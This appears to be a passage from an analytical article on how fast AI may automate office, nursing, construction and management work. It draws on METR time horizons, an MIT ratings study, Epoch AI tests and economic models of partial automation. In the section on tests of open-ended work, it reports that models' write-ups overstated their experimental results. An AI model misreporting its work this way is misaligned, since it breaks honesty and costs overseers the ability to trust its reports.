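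In March 2026, Mertens and colleagues used about 17,000 ratings to forecast that AI would complete most text-based tasks with 80% to 95% success by 2029. The July version moves the date to 2030 and raises the range to 88% to 97%. Both forecasts use the minimally sufficient standard. For work better than an average worker's, the July range is 78% to 91%. All these figures assume AI keeps improving at its recent pace, which the researchers consider optimistic because growth in computing power may slow.

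Even a 90% success rate may not be enough to leave AI unsupervised. The hospital in the earlier example can tolerate only one wrong dose in several thousand. Mertens and colleagues suggest that near-perfect success at average-worker quality could take until about 2035, though this estimate is much more uncertain.

### A rising tide or a crashing wave

Mertens and colleagues also asked how AI's success rate changes as tasks get longer. If the rate falls steeply, AI fails at nearly all tasks beyond a certain length, and a modest improvement suddenly enables it to do a new batch of them. They call this a crashing wave. If the rate falls gently, an improvement raises it a little for tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

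They found a rising tide, with the success rate falling by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task was ten times as long. In METR's 2025 data on software and research tasks, the fall was about four times as steep, measured in log-odds. The table applies both slopes to a hypothetical model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Time the task takes a person | MIT's slope | METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
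| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

Mertens and colleagues found that neither METR's very short tasks nor errors in the estimated task lengths could explain much of the difference. They think it most likely comes from the kind of work. One wrong step may stop a program from running, whereas a report may still be usable if a paragraph is weak. If they are right, sudden jumps in programming ability don't imply sudden jumps in other office work.

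### METR's task-length measure

METR expresses an AI system's ability as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve for how often the AI succeeds as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of around 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon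 of about one working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The MIT data give an even shorter doubling time, 2.7 months, but this doesn't mean faster progress, because when success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement is enough to match the old success rate on a task twice as long. Near the middle of the curves, each doubling of the task length AI can handle adds about 2 percentage points of success on a given task on MIT's slope and 8 on METR's. That success rate matters more to an employer than the doubling time does, and at those doubling times it would rise by about 9 points a year in the MIT data and 27 in METR's.

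The trend is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times in METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The estimates had become imprecise by early 2026, when few tasks in METR's set were hard enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks.

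Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete aren't equally large advances either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

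The week also refers to an unusual kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have complete instructions and can be scored automatically. METR times people who are as new to the task as a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knows the project would often be faster. METR also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

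This gap can be large, judging by OpenAI's records. In October its agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was probably no more than about three hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure of a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Extending METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI's figure would then be about 12 minutes.

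Naam's ratio probably exaggerates how much METR overstates AI's ability, because he estimated the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI scores, and OpenAI's researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But comparing the 50% points, which involves neither an estimated horizon nor an 80% success standard, still shows a more than tenfold gap. A one-week horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI could do a week of a programmer's real work, and even weaker evidence that it could do a week of a site manager's.

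### Tests of open-ended work

Much of a manager's work is deciding what is worth doing, and there is no answer key for such decisions. Research also involves decisions like these, and several groups tested AI on it in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a technique for training AI. Their techniques were compared with a recent human invention, unknown to the models, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

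This was a hard standard, because most human researchers wouldn't have invented the method either. The misleading write-ups are the more general problem, because a manager who has to repeat an agent's experiments to find out whether they worked saves little time by delegating them.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the pattern matches METR's November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

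Epoch AI also tested six models on more ordinary office work, using 11 tasks from its own staff's work that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on the marking scheme on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a later round with two newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

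Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't represent all office work. But they include graphic design, and the models had to find the relevant information themselves, whereas in the MIT study they were given it. Together with OpenAI's records, the results suggest that AI loses much of its advantage on messier tasks, even in the fields where it has advanced furthest.

### Why firms automate part of a task

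Even if AI could do a task well enough, a firm might still pay a person to do some of it, because the last few percentage points of accuracy are the most expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how a firm decides how accurate a system to pay for. In the model, greater accuracy saves more of people's time by leaving them less uncertainty to resolve, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

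In an invented example, a factory pays $100,000 a year for people to inspect parts by eye. It can buy either of two AI systems, alone or by splitting the cost equally with nine other factories.

| System | Wages saved | Net saving if one factory pays | Net saving if ten factories share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, costs $20,000 a year | $60,000 | $40,000 | $58,000 |
| 99% accurate, costs $70,000 a year | $90,000 | $20,000 | $83,000 |

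A factory buying on its own should choose the cheaper system and cut the hours people spend on inspection by 60%. If ten factories share the cost, they should buy the better system, which raises the automated share of the work from 60% to 90% even though neither system has become more capable.

Li and colleagues estimated the model for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that such systems could help with, and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurately each task must be done. If every firm had to develop its own system, only about 11% of this work, measured by pay, would be worth automating, and usually only in part. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves all the firms that need the same task done, and firms that adopt the shared system usually automate most of the task.

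Li and colleagues expect the proportion worth automating to be considerably larger than 11% for language models, which cover far more tasks and which thousands of customers already share. The effect of sharing should carry over to other fields. Refund requests are much the same at every online shop, so one supplier can spread its costs over all the shops. A hospital with its own forms, equipment and ward routines is closer to the single factory. Many management tasks are also particular to one company, which would make them expensive to automate even if the model itself were cheap.

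### Why the order of steps matters

Whether to give a task to AI also depends on the tasks before and after it. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, one check covers a whole run of AI steps, so it can be worth giving AI a step that a person does better.

Suppose a report has three steps. AI gets the first and last each right 95% of the time, and a person needs 15 minutes to check its work, whether she checks one step or all three. If she does the middle step herself, which takes 10 minutes, she has to check the first and last steps separately. The report then takes her about 42 minutes on average, including repeats after failures. If AI does all three steps, she checks once at the end and has AI redo all three if anything is wrong. This takes her less time on average if AI gets the middle step right more than about 40% of the time.

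AI could therefore improve from 10% to 35% on the middle step without changing how the firm works, but a further improvement to 45% would lead the firm to hand over all three steps. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better AI may have little effect for a while and then cause an abrupt reorganisation. This kind of crashing wave in deployment could happen even if capability rises as smoothly as the MIT study suggests.

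Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in Claude's usage records. The steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent. When different occupations share a similar step, people are also more likely to use AI for it in the occupations where they use AI for the neighbouring steps. This could partly reflect something else, such as good digital records for that whole stretch of work.

The order of steps is another reason to expect less automation in nursing than its written tasks suggest. A nurse examines a patient, writes a note, gives a drug, records it and answers a relative's question. The written steps are short and come between physical ones, so someone has to check each one separately. A developer, by contrast, can give an agent the whole sequence from bug report to tested change. Management includes both kinds of work. Preparing a budget is a long run of connected steps on a computer,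 while resolving a dispute between two employees alternates between conversation and paperwork.

### How fast organisations can change

A firm that hands whole sequences of tasks to AI usually has to redesign jobs, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that such human and organisational changes will determine the pace of AI's effects more than its capability will. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

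People who expect faster change reply that much of this delay comes from fitting AI in among human workers. A firm that automates a third of each job has to reorganise every job. If AI could do a whole job, the firm could brief it like a new employee and leave the surrounding jobs alone. New companies could also start with hardly any staff and have nothing to reorganise. The tutoring example from Demirer and colleagues fits this reply, since a complete AI tutor would do every step, so the AI's steps would not be scattered among human ones.

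The reply is sound for jobs done entirely on a computer, provided that AI becomes good enough, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that it isn't yet. It is less convincing for the three contrasting fields. An AI system that did everything a nurse does would need a body and a hospital willing to accept liability for it, and a construction firm would need robots that can work on an unfinished building. Management doesn't require physical work, but someone must have the authority to sign contracts and dismiss employees, and the law generally gives that authority to people.

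Competition between new and established firms would help settle the dispute. If whole-job AI removes most of the delay, companies with very few employees should start taking customers from larger rivals soon after AI meets an employee's standard, beginning in fields such as bookkeeping and customer support. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, the new companies will also spend years working out whom customers can call, who checks the work and who pays for mistakes.
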